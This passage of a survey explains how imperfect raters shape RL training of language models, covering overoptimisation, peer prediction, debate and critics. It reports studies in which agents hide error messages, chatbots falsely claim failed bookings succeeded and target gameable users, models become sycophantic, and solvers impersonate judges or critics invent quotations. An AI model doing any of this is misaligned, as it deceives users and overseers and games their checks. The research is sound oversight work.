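One explanation is that the model had seen the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain for Qwen but found that random rewards did little for a Llama model, or harmed it. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time and Llama 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no such sign of memorisation on another set, LiveMathBench. Accuracy there rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were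 correct, incorrect or random.

Another explanation is that the training algorithm, GRPO, limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer, which may favour whatever the model already does most often. Qwen often reasons by writing code, which works well on these problems. Researchers still disagree, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting experiments, including some in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement or made reasoning worse.

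*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that memorised problems can't fully explain why training with random rewards improves maths accuracy. It trained OLMo-2, an open model, with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. When an instruction to solve the maths problem came before the random tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The paper's proposed explanation is that the instruction still prompts useful behaviour that the model can already produce, and some random updates happen to strengthen it.

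A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the ratings were good. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the result with that of training on random rewards, using more than one family of models and test problems that are newer than the models.

### Choosing the highest score also selects for error

Developers often score many answers, say 100, once each and keep the best. An answer can come top because it is good, because the error was in its favour, or both. If quality and error are independent and both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with averages of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

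s × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If quality and random error both have a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error. The best-scoring of 100 answers scores about 3.5 on average and has an expected quality of about 1.8. A perfect rater would pick an answer with an expected quality of 2.5.

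Averaging four ratings of each answer cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises the expected quality of the winner to 2.2. Using the same 400 ratings on 400 different answers would raise it only to 2.1. Repeated ratings can therefore be better for picking a single winner, even though they were worse for comparing two methods.

A rater makes different mistakes on different days, but a reward model fitted to a limited number of ratings learns some of those mistakes and repeats them whenever it scores the same answer. An agent trained against the reward model can then learn to produce the answers that the model overrates.

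With Gaussian error, choosing from more answers still helps, because the winner's expected quality keeps rising, though more slowly than its score. Heavy-tailed error, in which huge mistakes are much more common than a Gaussian curve allows, is worse, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a freak error than from exceptional work. Suppose, for example, that scores are exact except that one answer in 1,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected quality of about 2.3. Among 10,000 answers, about ten will have the extra points and one of those will win, so the winner's expected quality falls to about 1.5, compared with 3.9 if the ratings were perfect.

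Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiments on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of the human, trained other reward models on its ratings, and then optimised agents against those models. The agents' true scores, given by the large model, rose at first and later fell, while the scores predicted by the trained models kept rising. Independent Gaussian error can't produce such a fall, so the trained models' errors must have been of a more harmful kind.

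Later work has tested the usual defences against over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a penalty for drifting from the original behaviour isn't enough if errors are heavy-tailed, because some agents can then earn very high rewards without doing better work than before. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have lighter tails. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share some errors.

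In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is only a rough guide to its value in training. In one, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the agent worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. In another, a checker far more accurate than its rival improved the trained agent by only 0.8 points. In a third, which involved no training, one judge caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. A judge that catches 17% of wrong answers has a false approval rate of 0.83, so its J is at most 0.17 even if it never rejects a correct answer.

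## When raters reward what looks good

The corrections for random error assume that raters make mistakes at the same rate on every kind of work. When the rate varies, more ratings can make the result worse.

### Why more ratings don't help

Suppose an agent can do either careful work, which succeeds 60% of the time, or showy work, which looks more finished but succeeds only 50% of the time. Raters wrongly reject 30% of successful work of either kind. They approve only 10% of failed careful work, because its faults are easy to see, but 40% of failed showy work.

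| | Careful work | Showy work |
|---|---|---|
| Good and approved | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Bad and approved | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Training on these ratings favors the worse work. With 100 ratings of each kind of work, careful work would still come out ahead by luck about one time in ten, but with 1,000 of each it almost never would.

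J, the share of a real difference that shows up in the ratings, is 0.6 for careful work and 0.3 for showy work, so an agent confined to either style would still learn to do it better. But when the two styles are compared, showy work gets higher ratings if raters approve more than 22% of its failures.

A developer who knew the error rates for each style could recover the true success rates. The backward correction gives (0.46 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.6 for careful work and (0.55 − 0.4)/0.3 = 0.5 for showy work. But she would have to know in advance that showiness affects the error rates and measure them separately for each style, and during training the agent may arrive at a style that nobody thought to test.

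One more point of real success (p) raises the pass rate, f + (1 − f − m)p, by 1 − f − m points, and one more point of false approval (f) raises it by 1 − p points. These gains are 0.6 and 0.4 points for careful work, and 0.3 and 0.5 for showy work. An agent that has settled on showy work therefore gains more from making its failures look good than from failing less, if both are equally easy to learn. This incentive is strongest on hard tasks, where p is low.

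### A smarter rater can still know less

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a rater who is smarter than the agent might not be good enough to solve the problem. Suppose somebody asks an agent for an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only needed to look at one picture to make the copy, but the rater may have to compare it with every existing picture to discover that it is a copy. She could still give it full marks even if she is a better artist and critic than the agent.

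The ideal case described earlier fails here because the steps the agent took to make the picture are evidence about its quality, and the rater may never see them.

Christiano proposed showing the rater those steps. This is easy if the agent looked at a particular painting while it drew, because the developer can show the rater that painting. It is much harder if the agent memorised the painting during training, because it then doesn't need to look at the painting while it draws. Christiano therefore suggested training the agent to explain its work as well as do it, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and its training images.

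A useful explanation sometimes lowers the rating. Suppose a copy scores 9 out of 10 if the rater doesn't know its source and 3 if she does, while an honest original scores 8. An agent rewarded only by the rating will copy and hide the source. The developer could add a bonus for revealing the source, but it would have to exceed 6 points to change the agent's behavior. A bonus that large also rewards copying, because a copy with its source revealed would then earn more than 9 points, compared with 8 for the original.

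The developer could give the same bonus for a truthful statement that the picture has no source. Checking that statement would mean comparing the picture with all the others again. The rater could also misjudge the explanations, since training may favour persuasive ones over informative ones. Christiano thought that training an agent to do both jobs would need a new approach.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

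Agents increasingly run commands and read web pages out of the user's sight, and the rater sees only a log or a final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training does in such cases, which they call *partial observability*, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and values the run at its average value under that belief. Her choices between runs follow the Bradley–Terry formula. She makes no other mistakes, so real raters could well do worse.

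A run then has a true value and an apparent value, the one the rater expects from what she saw. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is her overestimation. If it is lower, the difference is her underestimation. Averaged over many runs,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

With unlimited comparisons, and if each course of events always looks the same to the rater, training selects the policy with the highest average apparent value. Lang and colleagues define two ways this policy can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. *Deceptive inflation* means that the rater overestimates the agent more, which makes the agent look better. *Overjustification* means that the rater underestimates the agent less, but the agent does less valuable work. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going through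 last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the best-looking policy and the truly best policy are different. The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worth less, so the difference between apparent and true value must be larger for the trained policy. By the equation above, that requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The argument does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

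### A hidden error message

In their first example, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for computation. The rater sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, or it can add an instruction that discards any error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way. If it fails with errors discarded, the log shows only the drivers, as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

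Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Suppose also that a rater who sees only the drivers in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, which is worth 1, or to have hidden a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. She values that log at the average, −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

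| | Install normally | Install, discarding errors | Stop after the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Apparent value | 3.5 | 4.5 | −2.0 |

Training selects the agent that discards errors, which is deceptive inflation. The rater suspects a hidden failure half the time, but she still rates a run with no visible errors above one that openly fails. If the penalty for hiding a failure is r points, her suspicion has to exceed 5/(5 + r) for training to select normal installation. Here that threshold is 5/6, or about 83%.

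A rater's suspicion can also lead to bad behavior. Suppose the rater is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, and CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But the rater values the resulting log at −4.4, because it has no message about CUDA. An open attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, which is also the rater's average valuation. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts CUDA so that the rater won't suspect a hidden failure, a problem called overjustification.

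### A log that is too long

In the second example, the agent has installed Python, a programming language, and should now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The log records only errors by default, so it doesn't show a successful installation. The agent can ask for a full log, but the rater would rather not read one. A success with the default log is worth 5 points more than stopping after Python, and a failure is worth 1 point less. Suppose that a full log reduces the value of a success by 1 point, and that half of all attempts succeed.

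| | Install quietly | Install with a full log | Don't install |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Apparent value if silence suggests a 10% chance of success | −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Apparent value if silence suggests a 90% chance of success | 1.75 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

With the distrustful rater, the agent learns to produce the long log, which is overjustification. With the trusting rater, it learns not to install NumPy, because she gives it most of the credit for doing so even when it hasn't.

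Making the rater more trusting or more sceptical can't fix this example, because quiet installation, the option she wants, doesn't score highest at any level of trust. An agent that does nothing always leaves a silent log, while an agent that installs quietly leaves one only when the installation succeeds.

### When it helps to model the rater's beliefs

Part of the problem is that ordinary training treats the rater's judgment of the log as a judgment of what happened. A developer who knows how the rater interprets each log can sometimes work backwards from those judgments to how much the rater values each outcome. In the NumPy example, comparisons show that the distrustful rater values silence 0.5 points more than stopping, whose value can be found from other logs. If she gives silence a 10% chance of meaning success, a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points to her. When Lang and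 colleagues built the rater's beliefs into training, their simulated agent chose quiet installation with both the trusting and the distrustful rater, whereas ordinary training had failed with both.

In the CUDA example this doesn't work, because success looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent discarded errors. Her comparisons reveal only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. If she thinks the two are equally likely and the average is 10, each could be worth 10, or success with normal logging could be worth 0 and success with errors discarded could be worth 20. An agent that adopted the second reading would always discard errors. More comparisons can't show which reading is right, because both predict the same choices.

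In general, let B be a table of the rater's beliefs, with one row for each thing she might see and one column for each course of events, and let G list the true value of each course of events. Her choices depend only on the product BG. If a change D to these values satisfies BD = 0, then G and G + D produce identical feedback. Lang and colleagues define the *ambiguity* as the set of such changes that could come from changing the values of individual states, such as "CUDA installed". If this set contains only zero, the feedback determines what the rater wants, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. They also prove that, in this case, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values.

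They tried the method on four simulated cases, two from each example. It found the best policy in three, but in one of those the ambiguity remained and they attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the CUDA case in the table above, the agent kept discarding errors.

These were tiny problems with simulated raters whose beliefs the researchers had specified. Real raters' beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every possible state of a computer. For now, showing raters more of what happened looks more practical than modelling their beliefs. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive ratings from people who see everything with many cheap ones from people who don't.

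### Do models become more convincing without becoming more correct?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test with human raters. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. People judged work that the models produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each, with the story in front of them. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

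Wen and colleagues generated all the rewards automatically during training. For the story questions, they used either a general reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbots or a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks that the students tended to make.

| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
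|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues measured false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The raters of programs didn't try less hard, either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

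The trained models' wrong answers contained fewer obvious contradictions and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed the rater's first test.

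When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the original study's code and found that neither reward model received the story. The models in training received only its opening. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the opening didn't contain enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used to check. When they ran the original set-up themselves, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

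They then repeated one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the whole story, used a newer language model with a context window long enough to hold it, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. They didn't repeat the study with human raters, and they tested neither the task-specific reward model nor the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

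According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters have limited information too. That is true of many raters, but it doesn't explain why the agent should be unable to read the story. An agent that can't read the story can't raise p, and a reward model without the story couldn't reward it for doing so, so persuasion is the only way to score higher.

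The original results are therefore still good evidence that training can make wrong work more convincing to real people when the reward can't detect correctness, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The repeat experiment suggests that the same kind of reward can improve accuracy substantially when the answer can be checked.

### Learning which users to mislead

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say it has already led to misleading behaviour in real products, but attribute this to training on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid raters. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already co-led a study of training on user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The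 team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

One of their tasks closely resembles the hidden error message. A user asks the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. A later rating, given at the airport, might penalise the false claim, unless the chatbot also learned to keep the user from finding out. In other tasks, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or theft. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot had already been through safety training.

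Not every user would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues made only some users in the therapy-like conversations *gameable*, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when just 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This happens because training favours the highest expected rating in each situation, and the situation includes who the user is. Suppose gameable users approve 90% of harmful answers and everybody else approves 5%. If 2% of users are gameable, the average false approval rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%. A developer who tested raters as a single group would probably find that acceptable. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about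 the person who will rate it. Without that information, it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share.

The defences they tried only partly worked. In the therapy conversations, mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. The safety training did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), so the harmful chatbot looked safer. Before training, they also had another model remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but it talked users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

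All of these users were simulated, and the researchers chose tasks where they expected trouble, so the study can't show how common such behaviour would be with real customers. Williams and colleagues call the feedback unrealistic in the task where the chatbot advised people on whether to try something harmful. But their results show that a small minority of unreliable raters can be enough to produce such behaviour, and that an agent can treat that minority differently from everyone else.

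### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder case occurred in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

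The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data may have contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

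Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations and gave the new model to a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, but none that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. The users seemed to like the model, but the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably shared the error that had entered training. A larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely, but it probably wouldn't have removed that error.

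Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

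## Getting a signal from raters who never learn the truth

When an ordering system silently loses orders, the shop owner can't learn how good the work is by inspecting it or by waiting. Researchers have therefore tried basing rewards on things a developer can still observe, such as how well one answer predicts another or which answers a specialist can rule out.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for collecting honest feedback from people, scores each person's answers by how well they help predict someone else's. Suppose a teacher has lost the answer key to a test. If two pupils work out their answers separately, each one's answers will help predict the other's much better than made-up answers would.

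Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question without seeing one another's answers.
2. Another model, the predictor, estimates how likely participant B was to give the answer it gave. The predictor can be much weaker than the participants.
3. The predictor reads participant A's answer and makes the estimate again.
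4. A's score is log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).
5. The developer repeats this for every pair of participants and every predictor, and adds up each participant's scores.

If A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, A scores log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47, using natural logarithms. If the probability falls to 0.4, A scores −0.22. The predictor can learn how A's answers relate to B's from three earlier questions with both participants' answers, and it never sees the right answer.

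A scores little by agreeing with everybody else. If B was already 95% likely to give its answer, A scores only 0.02 for raising that probability to 97%. A can even score well by disagreeing with B, because somebody who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

### When honesty pays

Take a question with two equally likely answers, yes and no. A and B each form a view that is right 80% of the time, and they err independently, so their views agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If B is honest and the predictor trusts A, A's average score for reporting its own view is

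0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5) = 0.07.

If A always says yes, it scores −0.07 on average, and if it always says the opposite of what it thinks, it scores −0.21.

Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by being dishonest, which makes honesty an equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that an honest participant's expected score equals the mutual information between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer or leaving part of it out can't increase mutual information.

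The theorem assumes a *shared prior*, which means that all the participants and predictors assign the same probability to every possible combination of answers. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic, since models learn from different data. Their second theorem allows beliefs to differ within limits. With enough participants and predictors, nobody can then expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying. A sufficient number of each is

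(16C/ε) × log(C/ε + a/δ),

where C measures how strongly answers depend on one another and how far beliefs differ, a is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With C = 1, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, that is 720 participants and 720 predictors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the training experiment had four participants and one predictor, so the theorem says little about it.

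### Training with a very weak predictor

In that experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy was told to deceive. The predictor had only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions with known answers but kept those answers out of training.

They first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the verdicts of a 7B model that judged the answers directly.

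The same training had little effect on a model that hadn't first learned to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can restore honesty, but not that it can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The pairs were also fixed in advance, so the model had fewer chances to exploit the score than an agent that keeps producing new answers and learning from their scores.

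In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues had copies of the same model give either honest answers or false but convincing ones, and checked how well each kind of score distinguished the two. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to do better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a strong predictor can work out the answer itself, while a weak one has to rely on what A wrote, so a false answer misleads the weak predictor more and loses A more points.

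The pattern doesn't change steadily with predictor size, though. With Qwen2.5-7B participants, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 0.5B predictor, 44% with a 3B one and 74% with a 7B one. A developer would have to try several predictors on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

### How peer prediction can fail

By the theorem, no other equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but others can score just as high. If A and B both always say the opposite of what they think, they still agree 68% of the time and still score 0.07.

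The theorem also considers only one participant changing its behaviour at a time, so it doesn't cover collusion. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four. With a 7B predictor, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones. A 0.36B predictor worked better, since participants generally still lost points by switching from honesty to deception, even when most of the others were deceptive.

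Shared mistakes may be the more common problem, because participants can be honest and still wrong. Suppose two shop owners approve any ordering system that looks polished. Half of the systems do, and the owners agree 95% of the time about which ones. By reporting this impression, they score 0.49 on average, about seven times as much as participants who reported careful but imperfect views in the example above. A programmer who noticed the lost orders would score almost nothing, because her verdict wouldn't help predict theirs.

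Peer prediction was much worse at identifying correct answers than at identifying honest ones. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B predictor and −0.16 with a 7B predictor, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary 7B judge. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even when a score is useful. Averaged by subject, peer prediction scores followed accuracy closely in maths (0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56).

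### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some raters know only part of the truth, like the cardiologist who could rule out a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses such raters to estimate a model's accuracy on questions with K possible answers, with a specialist for each answer.

For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the specialist's option is the right one. A "yes" identifies the right option, while a "no", which the paper calls a *complementary label*, rules out one wrong option. Because the choice of specialist is random, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be ruled out.

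A right answer from the agent never matches the excluded option, and a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If h is the share of the agent's answers that match, then

h = (1 − accuracy)/(K − 1), so accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)h.

With four options and 10% matches, the agent's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%, although nobody has said which answers are right.

These labels also work as a reward. With four options, every right answer and two-thirds of wrong ones pass, so J is 1/3. Drawing the excluded option at random makes the error random, because every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. If the specialists chose which options to exclude, they might pick only implausible ones. The agent would then rarely match an excluded option, and its estimated accuracy would be close to 100%.

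The main drawback is the number of labels required. To be as precise as n full answers, the estimate needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) complementary labels. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Specialists' mistakes also matter more than usual. If 5% of the exclusions in the 70% example removed the right answer, matches would rise to 13% and the estimate would fall to 61%.

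The paper tested the method by using known answers to simulate specialists. On medical abstracts, a model's estimated accuracy was 68.8% from complementary labels and 70.4% from ordinary labels. Combining the two gave an estimate of 69.7%, with a smaller margin of error than either alone. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 10.8% from complementary labels and 19.4% from ordinary labels, but the first had a standard error of about 16 points.

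Two programs that search automatically for better agent designs also scored each design with complementary labels. The designs they found beat hand-made ones on science, maths and medical questions. The paper reports only the better result from two versions of the score, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. Real specialists would also sometimes be unsure, and their fields would overlap.

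### How a critic can help a rater

Another approach is to give the rater some of the knowledge she lacks. In Christiano's example of the copied picture, a critic with access to the original could show it to her, and she would only have to compare the two pictures.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. Training rewards the winner, so each side has an incentive to expose the other's false claims. Debate helps only if true claims are easier to defend before that judge than false ones.

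*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent tests with people. The 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

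The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because people who guessed again at random between the two options would also have risen from 41% to about 50%. Going by the percentages, about 92 people judged debates in this condition, so the 95% range for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%. Pooling the judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but having judges discuss the debate together did not improve it.

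*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat a single adviser, on claims about COVID-19. When the adviser argued against their first view, judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% accuracy. A second speaker may therefore help partly by keeping judges from being talked out of correct views.

Simpler kinds of help have done less well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always. Some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from the model on how to research them gave no overall advantage either.

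Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' study, in which people using a model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants who questioned the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the rater can.

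### When the judge is a weaker model

Results with model judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of when a critic helps. In its version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and its false rejection rate hardly changed.

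In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before training, a developer can measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so the judge didn't need to read several rounds of argument.

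Model critiques can mislead raters as well as help them. Elasky and colleagues cite studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but also included invented problems. Giving several raters the same critique may also make their errors more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives weak evidence of this from one reviewed paper. Four people who rated that paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

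Using several AI critics may not restore the variety. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 comments on 82 research papers. The AI reviewers were competitive with the best human ones, but their comments overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people at a large AI conference, who preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but a survey of opinions can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

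### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a critic can help during training. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve maths problems for a weaker judge that never saw the correct answers. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, the model that wrote the solution also played a critic that argued against it. If the solver earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r.

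| Reward during training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Its larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak, which matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the solver learned to write text that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

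The critic also exploited the judge. With no length limit, it won almost every time because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also limits how well the critic can explain a subtle fault. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and giving the solver a chance to reply helped.

Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Both studies used maths, where an objection is either right or wrong. A critic may be less useful for work that involves taste or values.

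### Training on a model's own verdict

The cheapest option is to ask a model whether an answer is correct and use its response as the reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way on grade-school maths. The model judged its own solutions, and its reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

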